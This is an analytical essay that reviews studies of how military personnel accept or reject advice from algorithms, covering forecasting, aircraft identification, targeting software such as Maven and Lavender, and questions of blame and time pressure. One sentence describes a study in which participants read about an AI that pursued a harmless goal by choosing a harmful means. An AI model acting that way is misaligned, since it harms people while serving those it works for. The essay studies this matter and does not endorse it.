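In their fourth experiment, Logg and colleagues recruited 301 online workers and 70 US national security professionals, whose work is closer to a commander's. The professionals were mostly government employees and contractors. Everyone guessed a person's weight from a photograph and estimated the probability of three events. They then saw advice labeled as coming from an algorithm or from other people, and could revise their answers.

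The online workers, like the lay participants in the earlier experiments, gave the advice more weight when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals gave it little weight under either label, less than the 0.3 or so typical in studies of advice. They were just as unreceptive to advice from people, so this is advice discounting rather than algorithm aversion.

The two groups were about equally accurate when the advice seemed to come from people. When it seemed to come from an algorithm, the online workers were more accurate than the professionals, and Logg and colleagues conclude that the professionals paid for ignoring it. That conclusion rests on three forecasts:

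| Event | Probability in the advice | Did it happen? | Brier score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla delivers more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016 | 20% | No | 0.08 |
| A North American or EU government imposes sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage by the end of 2016 | 12% | Yes | 1.55 |
| Britain formally begins leaving the EU before July 2017 | 54% | Yes | 0.42 |

The Brier score here adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so it runs from 0 to 2, twice the range of the version used earlier for parole. The advice averaged 0.68, so a person who adopted it completely would have done worse than someone who answered 50% to every question, which scores 0.5. Luck also played a large part. Tesla fell only 3,770 cars short of passing the threshold, and if it had sold them, the advice on that question would have scored 1.28 instead of 0.08.

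The advice may well have been good when the participants saw it. It came from a forecasting tournament with thousands of entrants, and unlikely things sometimes happen. But three outcomes are too few to show that it was good, or that ignoring such advice usually makes professionals less accurate. The evidence that the participants ignored it is much stronger.

It's also unclear how expert the professionals were. When asked how often they made forecasts at work, on a scale from 1 (barely ever) to 7 (several times a day), they averaged 3.73, compared with 2.29 for the online workers, so many of them evidently didn't forecast much. They were also older on average than the online workers, and 67 of the 70 were men, so something other than their profession may explain the difference between the groups.

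A smaller experiment produced a similar pattern among soldiers. *Leading the Convoy* compared 29 members of US special operations forces with 126 undergraduates. Participants chose a route for a convoy after an automated tool and a human adviser had recommended different ones. A significantly larger share of the soldiers than of the students chose a route that neither had recommended. The soldiers were also somewhat less likely to follow the tool, but that difference could easily be due to chance, and the two groups followed the human adviser about equally often.

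The soldiers also saw less risk in the situation than the students did and found the task less demanding. Perhaps they had driven enough real convoys to judge the routes for themselves, or perhaps they didn't take a simulated convoy seriously. The soldiers were 38 on average and the students were 19, so age could explain some of the difference.

Researchers cannot randomly assign military experience, but they can randomly make some people feel like experts. Hood (2023), in *The Devil You Don't Know*, a monograph from the US National Intelligence University, did this with online workers who had to decide which films to produce. Some received tips that helped them in a short test, and they then rated themselves as experts. An AI system then recommended producing or cancelling each film. When its recommendations switched unexpectedly from words to numbers, or the reverse, people who felt like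 novices followed them more often, while those who felt like experts did not. The effect is narrow, and in the first of the two experiments it was only marginally significant (p = 0.07). But these people had no real expertise in film production, so feeling like an expert may be enough to change how someone responds to a machine.

### Imagery analysts with an AI assistant

Hood also ran an experiment with working intelligence analysts. Seventy-five people with a background in satellite imagery began it, and the 47 who finished had an average of eight years' experience. They counted the four-door cars in four blurry satellite images, with an AI system's count shown beside each image. Some analysts saw only the count, while others also saw a table of statistics for six models and learned how to pick the best-fitting one.

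Analysts who saw the table were off by 3.9 cars on average, compared with 6.1 for those who saw only a number. The two groups' answers were about equally far from the AI's counts, so the first group's smaller error didn't come from following the AI more closely. The analysts also misjudged their own behaviour, as those who saw only a number thought they had relied more on the AI than the other group thought it had.

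Hood used no AI and generated the "AI" counts at random around the correct answer, so following one closely could easily lead an analyst to a wrong answer. The experiment therefore can't show whether analysts reject a superior algorithm. It suggests that an explanation can make people work more carefully without making them more willing to accept advice. That would be useful, but 47 people are too few to establish it.

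In another experiment, 124 current and former business analysts and editors from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, counted errors in written passages. Half could choose between the simple and detailed formats, and about two-thirds of them chose the simple one. Of those with a choice, 89% finished the task, compared with 45% of those without one. Having a choice also seemed to make users of the simple format as accurate as users of the detailed one, but they still relied on the AI no more than before. The accuracy result is hard to interpret because more than half of the people without a choice dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually diligent. The completion result doesn't have this problem, and it matches the experiments on adjusting a forecast, in which a small amount of control also made people more willing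 to take part.

### Crowd forecasts that agencies paid for and ignored

An agency can also fail to use an algorithm without any analyst rejecting its advice. From 2010 to 2020, US intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market, in which staff traded points on events such as a North Korean nuclear test. A price of 0.60 for a contract that paid 1 point if a test occurred implied a chance of about 60%. About 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts, which were more accurate than the predictions in ordinary intelligence reports.

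The agencies also funded a public forecasting competition. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, asked people for probabilities and used an algorithm that gave more weight to forecasters with the best records. Its forecasts were even more accurate. Both systems are algorithms in the broad sense, because each uses a fixed procedure to turn many people's opinions into a single forecast.

Analysts hardly used either the prediction market or the Good Judgment Project. For *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew about the projects. One estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had ever cited the market. None knew of any attempt to use the Good Judgment Project's type of forecast in a finished report.

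Fifteen of the 25 blamed bureaucratic politics, 14 said that decision makers weren't interested in numerical probabilities, and 12 said that people didn't know how accurate the forecasts were. Only two mentioned difficulty of use, and only two mentioned a lack of transparency.

The market's history illustrates the bureaucratic problem. The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the intelligence community, took charge of the market and then handed it back to the research agency that had helped launch it. That agency's job was to develop new methods rather than run them, and funding ended in 2020. Some analysts also had personal reasons to stay away. One interviewee thought that mid-level officials would fear a system that recorded their mistakes. An analyst who had ignored the forecasts said, "I truly did not know it was valuable at all."

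Another interviewee argued that major foreign policy decisions rarely depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. That may describe how officials think, but it is a weak reason to ignore the numbers, because the difference matters whenever someone's threshold for acting lies between them. An ambassador who would evacuate an embassy if the chance of an attack passed 30% should keep staff there at 20% and evacuate them at 40%.

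These interviews are better evidence of what insiders believe than of what caused the neglect. Samotin and colleagues had asked how to make such projects permanent, and they sorted the answers into possible obstacles, counting an obstacle if any one researcher thought an answer related to it. Even so, interviewees seldom mentioned transparency, which is striking given how much effort researchers put into explaining algorithms. Most analysts seem never to have wondered how the forecasts worked. Interviewees thought that a senior official who asked to see the forecasts would have done more good. Fifteen of them also favoured requiring analysts to mention a relevant crowd forecast and explain any disagreement with it, though others feared that analysts would treat this as a formality.

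American forces have been much keener on software for finding targets. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, describe the Maven Smart System, which combines imagery and other data to help staff identify targets. With Maven, 20 people in the army's 18th Airborne Corps achieved results comparable to those of a 2003 Iraq war targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 support staff. Maven greatly reduced the army's work, while crowd forecasts added to busy analysts' reading. Doctors similarly adopted note-writing software much faster than software that checked their diagnoses.

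### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

In 2022 Horowitz and Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries responded to advice when identifying aircraft. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile by checking the shape of its wings and tail. They then received an opinion from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. They changed it more often for the human when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but more often for the AI when testing was described as still under way. People with a moderate background in AI relied on it most.

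In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier public sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They report that in the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. They classed failing to follow correct AI advice as algorithm aversion, and report rates of 44.4% for the cadets and 45.1% for the civilians. They conclude that the cadets were better at resisting bad advice but just as reluctant to accept good advice.

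The result for bad advice holds up better than the result for good advice. Kahn and colleagues describe their analysis as covering trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer and the participant then switched, but the numbers don't fit that description. Each cadet had five easy rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so the expected number of easy trials with AI advice is

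236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524

The percentages for cadets are based on 516 trials, which is close to that total. If Kahn and colleagues had counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the cadet, there should have been roughly half as many, so they seem to have also included trials in which it agreed.

This makes the rates for wrong advice look too low, because only about half of the trials included wrong advice. The cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of the roughly 258 trials that contained it, or about 8%, and the civilians did so in about 18%. A separate analysis by Kahn and colleagues, limited to trials with wrong advice, gives almost the same figures (8.3% and 18.2%). The cadets still followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians.

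The aversion figure is affected much more. Kahn and colleagues counted 229 cases of aversion among cadets in roughly 258 trials with correct advice, but a cadet whose first answer was right had no reason to change it. Cadets were right 77% of the time in the practice rounds. If they did as well in the easy rounds, their first answer was already right in about 199 of the 258 trials. That would leave only about 30 real refusals in the roughly 59 trials where correct advice could have helped. These estimates are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit, but 44% is almost certainly not the rate at which cadets rejected advice they needed. The similar figures for the two groups also don't show that they were equally averse.

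Even the real refusals may not have been mistakes. The researchers randomly chose whether each recommendation was right, so the AI was right only about half the time. A cadet who was right 77% of the time should usually have ignored it. The experiment therefore tests whether future officers can resist advice from an inaccurate AI, not whether they would reject an AI more accurate than they are.

The experiment also provides a fair test of whether cadets treat machines differently from people, because the descriptions of the two advisers were otherwise identical. Cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of trials with AI advice and 6.1% of trials with human advice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They responded much more to the adviser's credentials, changing their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser had undergone extensive testing and 4.6% when it had not. Giving more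 weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible in general, although the credentials meant nothing in this experiment.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training explains the cadets' resistance to bad advice, but they acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were better at the task than the civilians, who were right in only 52% of the practice rounds, barely more than by guessing. The difference in resistance remained after adjusting for practice accuracy, age, sex and attitudes to AI. But the cadets also took the test three years after the civilians, by which time chatbots had made AI's mistakes familiar to millions of people.

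Surveys of more senior officers can't supply the missing evidence, because they record opinions rather than decisions. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) found that officers at two US war colleges expressed more trust in AI when it was used for non-lethal purposes, with some human control and international oversight.

### Israeli personnel deciding whether to strike

The clearest evidence of algorithm aversion in a military setting comes from two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, reported in *Black Box Warfare* (Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky, 2026). The researchers built a close replica of a real system that recommends targets. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) explains that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the software. The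 difference was greatest when the strike was likely to cause heavy collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

This study is closer to a commander's decision than counting cars or forecasting Tesla's sales, and its sample is far larger than those of the other military studies. Unlike the American professionals and the cadets, the participants treated the machine differently from people. The decision to kill may explain why, especially since the gap widened as the expected harm grew. But the studies also differ in country, task and method, so this is only a plausible guess.

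It is unclear whether the participants were making a mistake. Neither the abstract, reproduced in Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, nor Shereshevsky describes the system as more accurate than human intelligence officers. If participants had no evidence about its accuracy, demanding more evidence before approving a strike that could kill many civilians seems reasonable. The two summaries also report no standard for which strikes should have gone ahead, so a lower approval rate can't be read as a higher error rate.

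The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's post, the second experiment showed three pieces of source data behind each recommendation. If so, the comparison is partly between two experiments, which may have differed in other ways. The gap could have closed because participants approved more of the software's strikes or because they approved fewer of the human officers', and the consequences for people in the target area would be very different. According to the abstract, explanations encouraged "more thoughtful evaluations", which would be an improvement whichever way the approval rate moved.

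This result is more encouraging about explanations than that of the bicycle-rental experiment. The Israeli participants apparently saw the evidence for a particular target, not just a general description of the model. An officer can check whether a phone intercept shows that a fighter is in a building, and so has a reason to accept or reject that specific recommendation. Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

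An article from the Australian Army Research Centre describes realistic simulations in which participants decided whether to use lethal force, sometimes with input from an AI system. The input made no detectable difference to their choices. The researchers had expected people to give it at least some consideration, but concluded that they may not always do so.

### Conflicting reports from operations

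Reports from actual operations include apparent cases of both errors. In the most famous example of people rejecting a correct machine, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

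The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had recorded an aircraft that was climbing and sending a civilian identification code. Crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship and had sent a military code, and the captain acted on their reports. On this account, the crew misread or misreported accurate data during a gun battle with Iranian boats, and the captain didn't overrule a recommendation that he had seen and understood. This was a terrible failure of people working with a machine, but it isn't good evidence that they distrusted Aegis because it was a machine.

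Accounts of Israel's war in Gaza suggest the opposite problem. *Black Box Warfare*, in a passage quoted in another comment on Schneier's post, cites reports about Lavender, a system that picked out suspected fighters. It reportedly identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the war, and operators approved some of them in as little as 20 seconds. Some readers will probably think these reports contradict the aversion that the same researchers found in their experiments.

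The reports are disputed. The Israeli military said in 2024 that its analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues think that the early accounts of approvals within seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. Sharma, in *Human-in-the-loop Dilemmas*, emphasises that operators still made the final decision to strike. This is true of any decision-support system, and although it means they could refuse, it does not show how carefully they checked.

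Even if the 20-second approvals happened, they might not reflect trust in the software. Reviewing 37,000 targets would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, and more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each. A commander who sets a low threshold and expects hundreds of decisions a day can get quick approvals from officers who privately doubt them. Training officers to resist automation bias would do little in a unit whose orders leave no time for judgement.

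The same difficulty arises with a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab during the US-Israeli war on Iran in 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that the strike killed about 120 children, and that Maven helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war. Press reports based on US officials blame old intelligence, unheeded warnings, and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026).

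Each suggested cause would call for a different response. If the database still listed the school as a military building, human analysts using it could have made the same mistake, and officers' attitudes to AI may have had little to do with it. If someone warned that the building was a school and the staff went ahead because the software ranked it highly, that would be automation bias and a failure to act on a broken-leg case. If the staff dismissed the warning because they were in a hurry, or because it came from someone junior, they might have done the same without the software. Investigators could distinguish between these possibilities by finding out who saw what before the strike, and when.

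## How the conditions of command differ from those of the studies

Whether these findings apply to a commander depends on how closely a commander's situation resembles that of the students, physicians and judges in the studies. Egami and Hartman (2023), in *Elements of External Validity*, break the problem into four questions. Are the people, the treatment (what the researchers did to them), the outcome and the setting alike? In a simplified version of their notation, an experiment estimates

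effect in the study = average, over the people studied, of Y(treated, c) − Y(untreated, c)

where Y is the outcome and c is the setting. An army wants to know

effect in command = average, over commanders, of Y′(treated′, c′) − Y′(untreated′, c′)

where each prime marks something that may differ. In Dietvorst and colleagues' first study, most of the people were young adults, the treatment was watching a model make 15 forecasts, the outcome was a choice worth at most $10, and the setting was a laboratory. The military equivalent might be a brigade commander who sees targeting software make mistakes on an exercise and later, in a war, decides whether to approve a strike. All four elements have changed.

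A difference between commanders and the people studied is a problem only if it changes how they respond to the treatment. Commanders are older than students, for example, but this matters only if age affects how people react to an algorithm's errors. In that first study, seeing the model err cut the share of people who used it by about 40 percentage points. Expecting exactly the same drop among officers takes much stronger assumptions than expecting some drop.

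Egami and Hartman add that no experiment's findings apply to every purpose, so anyone who doubts a finding should say where they want to apply it. Whether a finding applies to approving one strike is a separate question from whether it applies to choosing a campaign plan.

### Commanders and the people in the experiments

In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Kertzer examined political scientists' long-standing suspicion that leaders behave differently from the students and online volunteers in most experiments. He collected experiments that researchers had run in the same form on ordinary people and on political elites, including politicians, civil servants and military officers. Only 19 of the 162 treatments (12%) had significantly different effects on the two groups, after a correction for the false positives that so many tests would produce.

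The finding is weaker than it looks. *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) removed placebos and other unsuitable treatments and pooled similar ones. The share of treatments that affected elites and the public differently then rose to 23%. More importantly, only 28 treatments had significantly changed the public's answers and only 30 the elites'. Similar responses reveal very little when a treatment changes neither group's answers. Of the treatments that changed the public's answers, 43% affected the two groups differently, as did 63% of those that changed the elites' answers.

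Those higher figures probably exaggerate the gap, because choosing treatments that had a significant effect on one group favours cases where luck inflated that group's response. The true figure may well be between 12% and 63%, which is too wide a range to support a firm conclusion.

Kertzer also compared the two groups' attitudes, using their answers to 1,504 foreign policy survey questions asked since 1975. Much of the disagreement came from the elites' characteristics, such as their demographic background, rather than from their expertise. But expertise may still matter for some questions. National Affairs' *Martial arts* summarises a study that ran identical experiments on State Department employees and the American public. The employees were more opposed to attacking other democracies and had stronger preferences about war and peace in general.

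These experiments tested political choices rather than advice from software, so they bear on commanders only indirectly. The results give little support to the idea that important people have a different psychology. They can't show how someone responds to an algorithm that competes with a skill they have practised for 20 years. The evidence described earlier on baseball fans and senior computer staff suggests that such a skill does matter.

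Commanders also have a staff, whereas most participants decided alone. In three large experiments, Kertzer and others found that groups were just as prone as individuals to several biases that favour conflict, whether or not the group had a leader. In a later experiment, groups judging an adversary's resolve changed their minds less than individuals did when new information arrived. If military staffs behave the same way, a staff that has already agreed on what the enemy will do may discount an algorithm more than any one of its officers would. That seems a bigger danger for a campaign plan, which a staff debates for weeks, than for a decision about a single target.

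The artificiality of experiments may matter less than critics suppose. Kertzer and colleagues varied how hypothetical and how detailed survey scenarios were. They found no evidence that making a scenario hypothetical changed the results, but adding detail weakened the effects. Real command is full of detail, so a label such as "AI" might influence an officer less than it influences someone reading a short paragraph. Surveys still cannot reproduce the knowledge that people will die.

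### Feedback and repetition

Kahneman documented errors in intuition, while the psychologist Gary Klein studied experts whose intuition worked, such as fire commanders. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two tried to work out when each of them was right. They agreed that a person can develop reliable intuition only if the environment contains stable cues to what will happen and the person has enough practice, with rapid and clear feedback, to learn them. A person's confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to whether it is reliable.

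Klein's fire commanders met both conditions. They recognised the kind of fire they faced, thought of one plan, imagined carrying it out, and changed it if they foresaw a problem. They rarely compared options. Kahneman and Klein report that researchers have found the same method in military command and control.

They class warfare with poker, as an uncertain activity in which good moves reliably improve the odds. They give no evidence for this, and even if it is true, warfare meets only the first condition. A poker player plays thousands of hands and sees how each one ends, while an officer fights few battles and may learn little from their results.

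Some military tasks provide much better practice than others. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that found expertise among photo interpreters and test pilots but poor performance among intelligence analysts and court judges. When one person is skilled at some tasks in a job but not others, they call it "fractionated expertise". An officer who is excellent at recognising a missile launcher in an image may be no better than a newspaper reader at predicting whether bombing will make a government negotiate. Kahneman and Klein regard long-term political forecasts as almost impossible for anyone, and many campaign plans depend on such forecasts.

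Poor feedback should make commanders more likely to reject a good algorithm, because nothing corrects an inflated opinion of their own judgement. Kahneman saw such overconfidence in himself when he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he remained just as sure of each new one. That is only one man's recollection, but the students in Sieck and Arkes's study also kept overruling a better equation after seeing 120 answers.

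Poor feedback also makes it harder to build a good algorithm. Kahneman and Klein's requirements for building one include a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases and little risk that changing conditions will make it obsolete. A campaign plan lacks most of these, so the person writing it may have weak intuition and no better algorithm to reject.

Even for single targets, officers may learn little from experience because their own decisions determine what they see. An officer who calls off a strike may never discover what was in the building. In research described in Workplace Insight's *Even when machines make better decisions than humans, people still override them*, Francis de Véricourt and a co-author argue that someone can keep overruling a better machine without distrusting machines, because the work prevents them from finding out whether the machine is more accurate than they are.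 According to Neuroscience News' *Learning Bias, Not Distrust*, de Véricourt says that people lack chances to learn from a machine unless they continually take its advice into account.

Suppose an officer is right 60% of the time when the officer and the software disagree. By a rough calculation, someone would have to score about 194 disagreements to have an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 5% significance level, that the officer does better than a coin toss. If the officer overrides 12% of recommendations, as the bail judges did with recommendations to release, it would take about 1,600 recommendations to produce that many disagreements. A busy targeting cell might reach 1,600 recommendations within weeks, if it could check the outcomes, but no general will ever choose that many campaign plans.

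### An enemy who adapts and deceives

An enemy has a strong incentive to study targeting software and mislead it, whereas patients don't disguise their symptoms to defeat a diagnostic program. Recht's argument for statistical rules depends on the assumption that the future will resemble the past, and this kind of deception breaks it.

Suppose software flags 100 objects as missile launchers, and 90 of them are. The enemy then sets out 90 decoys that the software can't distinguish from real launchers.

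share of alerts that are right = real launchers flagged / (real launchers flagged + ordinary errors + decoys flagged)

The share falls from 90% to 90/190, or 47%. An officer who knew nothing else about an alert and thought both kinds of error equally bad would now do slightly better by rejecting every alert, even though the software's test record would still be 90%.

Deception therefore makes broken-leg cases more common, because the enemy creates them on purpose. An officer who hears from a scout that one launcher is made of wood has good reason to override that alert. A general suspicion that any launcher might be wooden is a much weaker reason, because it applies equally to every alert and can't help the officer decide which ones to reject. It may, however, be a reason to lower the whole system's rating.

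People are also easy to fool. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies used dummy equipment, false radio traffic and double agents to persuade German commanders that the main attack would come at Calais. Since both software and staff officers can be deceived, a commander choosing between them needs to know which the enemy deceives more often.

If a trick works on one copy of a program, it will probably work on every copy, while officers vary in what they notice. Michael Hay, a US Army research psychologist, notes in an article for the Modern War Institute that people who use generative AI also tend to arrive at similar solutions, which could make the actions of different units easier for an enemy to predict.

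That danger may be greatest for campaign plans. An enemy who deceives the software about one target may cause a missile to be wasted, but an enemy who can predict the plan may be able to prepare for all of it. However, planners have more time to look for signs of deception, and they can ask people who distrust the software to argue against its plan.

### Software that nobody has tested in this war

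In the experiments where people wrongly rejected an algorithm, the researchers knew the algorithm was better. Commanders rarely know this, because their results usually come from exercises, a manufacturer or another war.

Hay compares military AI to the M16 rifle, which the US Army issued widely in Vietnam before it understood the rifle's faults. Soldiers received little training and no cleaning kits, and rifles jammed in firefights. Most of the British army's first tanks also broke down or got stuck on the Somme in 1916. Both weapons later proved useful, but the soldiers who distrusted them early weren't necessarily opposed to new technology.

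The evidence for some current tools is thin. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, examined software that labels people, vehicles and buildings on a screen. Armies assume that these labels reduce mistakes, but the researchers knew of no evidence that they do. The labels had no detectable effect in the researchers' simulations, described earlier, but this may be true only in simple situations where people trust their own eyes.

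How sure should a commander be before relying on such a tool? Suppose it will be 10 percentage points more accurate than the staff if this war resembles the tests, and 20 points less accurate if it doesn't. Using it improves expected accuracy only if the chance of resemblance is above two in three:

10 × p > 20 × (1 − p), so p > 2/3

A commander who puts the chance at one half is right to refuse, even if the tool later turns out to work well.

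A commander who has refused to use an algorithm would be wrong to keep refusing without trying to find out more. For single targets, the staff can run the software alongside their own work without using its output, then compare the two where they can check the outcome. They can't do this for campaign plans, because a war game tests a plan only against the assumptions written into the game, so uncertainty about a planning tool may last for the whole war.

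Commanders may also come to trust a machine too much. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes people as slow to trust information from machines such as radar, but more willing to defer to a machine once they believe it works, even when there are signs that it is wrong. If so, a commander's early refusal to use a tool does not reliably predict how the same commander will treat it a year later. Commanders might trust a tool most after it has worked well against last year's enemy, just as it becomes less accurate.

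### Blame for following and blame for defying

Hay expects fear of blame to make commanders follow machines. An officer who trusted intuition and was wrong may look reckless, while one who followed the software can claim to have used the best tool available. But in Allen and Choudhury's computer support study, experienced staff rejected good advice because they felt more accountable for any damage that accepting it might cause.

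Surveys of the public give Hay's prediction some support. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three experiments with a representative American sample. The more autonomous a drone was, the less people blamed its operator when a mistake killed civilians. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern outside war. Fifty participants read about an AI that received a harmless goal and chose a harmful way to achieve it. On average, they rated the AI's blame at 78 and its user's at 45.

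Neither result applies well to a commander. Decision-support software doesn't act alone, and an officer who approves a strike has chosen the means as well as the goal. The ratings also came from members of the public, while an officer's career depends on the judgment of superiors, investigators and perhaps a court. The mock jurors who judged physicians more leniently for accepting standard advice from an AI are a closer comparison, but a commander in a new kind of war may have no equivalent of medicine's accepted standard of care.

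Blame probably depends as much on what the software recommends as on whether the officer obeys it. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are the same. An officer who rejects a recommendation to strike, and lets an enemy escape, has failed to act, while one who strikes after the software advised against it has both acted and ignored a warning. Blame would then push officers towards restraint whatever the software recommends. If the software mostly proposes strikes, that restraint would look like algorithm aversion. *AI in the Sky* offers some support for treating the two cases separately. In its surveys, participants judged a human pilot, a drone or an AI that had to decide whether to launch a missile at terrorists and risk killing a child. How they divided blame between humans and machines depended on whether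 the strike went ahead.

The same reasoning favors the opposite choice when inaction is the more visible failure. A ship's captain who ignores an alert and loses the ship can expect to be blamed for not acting.

Software also changes what investigators can prove. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues that AI systems can strengthen accountability by recording what information the staff considered and which options they rejected. Such a record could protect an officer who had a good reason to override the system, if the officer wrote it down. It would also make a bad override much easier to find, so cautious officers might accept advice they doubted.

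Officers may feel less responsible as well as fear less blame. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, a study from Belgium's Royal Military Academy, gave participants moral dilemmas with an aggressive AI adviser, a cautious one or none. The advice influenced their decisions, and they reported less responsibility with either adviser than with none. But an indirect measure suggested that they felt more control in the moral dilemmas, so the drop in reported responsibility doesn't show that they stopped feeling that the choices were their own. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) warns of the opposite problem, that staff may feel too responsible for technology that is only one part of a complex system.

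Blame matters most in decisions about single strikes, because each has a time, a place, identifiable victims and usually one officer who approved it. Many people contribute to a campaign plan, and its failure may take years to become clear. A general who loses a campaign is unlikely to escape blame by pointing to the software, so following it offers less protection.

### Orders to use the software

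Most physicians can choose not to use a diagnostic aid, and the bail judges were free to overrule the score. A commander may have less choice, because a superior can order the whole headquarters to use a system or forbid it.

Officers who are ordered to use an algorithm may still not trust it. In Dietvorst's 2018 experiments, most people who had to use an unaltered model stopped using it once they were free to refuse. Soldiers are more used to obeying than online volunteers are, and an army can keep the order in force. But officers who must consult a recommendation can still give it no weight, and if they had to justify every override in writing, some would comply only to avoid the paperwork.

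Users can also resist an order to give software up. The Stanford Daily's *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (2026) reports that Pentagon staff resisted phasing out Anthropic's AI model, Claude, after the Trump administration declared the company a supply-chain risk. Claude was already part of their work, and they estimated that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. This is one episode in an opinion article, and the staff may have cared more about the delay than about Claude's accuracy. But it suggests that once software is part of military work, aversion to it may not be the main difficulty.

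Hierarchy affects commanders in a less obvious way, because much of what reaches them has passed through other people. Suppose an analyst moves halfway from a first estimate towards the software's, the intelligence chief moves halfway towards the analyst's, and the commander moves halfway towards the chief's. If each of them sees only the report from the level below, the software's weight in the final estimate is

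0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

Each person in this chain gives the advice they receive a weight of 0.5, which is above average. Even so, a commander with no aversion to algorithms might make a decision that hardly reflects the software's estimate. Showing the commander the original estimate would help more than training the commander to trust AI.

For decisions about single targets, superiors can remove one legitimate reason for an officer to disagree with an algorithm, which is a difference in aims. The Virginia judges departed from the risk scores partly because they had an aim that the scores ignored. An army can tell its officers how much civilian harm is acceptable for a given kind of target and build the same limit into the software. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* distinguishes such local goals, which belong to a mission or one decision within it, from the global goals that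 guide a whole operation. An officer writing a campaign plan has to help decide the global goals, often with politicians who disagree, so there may be no settled aim to build into an algorithm.

### Too little time and too many decisions

Software such as Maven has shortened the time between finding a target and deciding whether to attack it. Kahn and colleagues report that senior commanders in the war with Iran got information for decisions within minutes, rather than the hours or days it had once taken. The physicians and judges in the earlier studies also worked quickly, but the computer usually didn't set their pace.

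People in a hurry will probably accept the easiest answer, which for those using software is often the one on the screen. Hay describes NASA experiments in which flight crews used electronic checklists with automated cues. When the cues were wrong, these crews followed them more often than crews with paper checklists did, and talked less before acting. Reliable software can make this worse. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found more automation bias when a system was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied, presumably because people had stopped checking.

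Under time pressure, the easiest answer is sometimes the officer's own. Experts who work like the fire commanders Klein studied consider one option and look for another only if the first seems unlikely to work. An officer who recognises a situation before the software responds may never seriously consider its answer. The *Vincennes* crew, who misreported accurate data, may be an example. So time pressure could make officers more likely to accept bad advice from software and more likely to reject good advice. Which error increases may depend on whether the software or the officer reaches an answer first.

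The military experiments can't distinguish between these possibilities. The West Point cadets had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft, but the researchers changed the difficulty of the images along with the time limit, and nobody made the same judgements with an AI adviser and without time pressure.

The number of decisions is a separate problem from the time available for each. If officers spent 15 minutes reviewing each of the 1,000 targets that American forces reportedly struck in Iran in one day, the reviews would take 250 hours, or about 32 officers each working an eight-hour shift. A military that can strike 1,000 targets in a day can probably find 32 reviewers, so if targets at that scale aren't reviewed carefully, it is partly because senior commanders chose not to assign enough people.

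Campaign planners make few decisions and may have weeks for each, which should give them more chance to catch the software's mistakes. But the software may have narrowed their choices before they started, and generals can hardly reinstate a plan they never saw. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* (2026) points out that AI increasingly affects which information gets priority and which options look credible.

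### Fear of a faster enemy

Commanders have reason to fear that an enemy who decides faster will strike first. A hospital that ignores a good diagnostic program may serve its patients badly, but it faces no such threat. Kahn and colleagues suggest that this fear could lead officers to hand decisions to software they know makes mistakes, and note that the United States, China and Russia are all experimenting with such systems.

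Delegating to less accurate software can be sensible if a late decision is worthless. Count each correct strike as a gain of 1 and each wrong one as a loss of h. Then

expected value = chance of acting in time × [accuracy − h × (1 − accuracy)]

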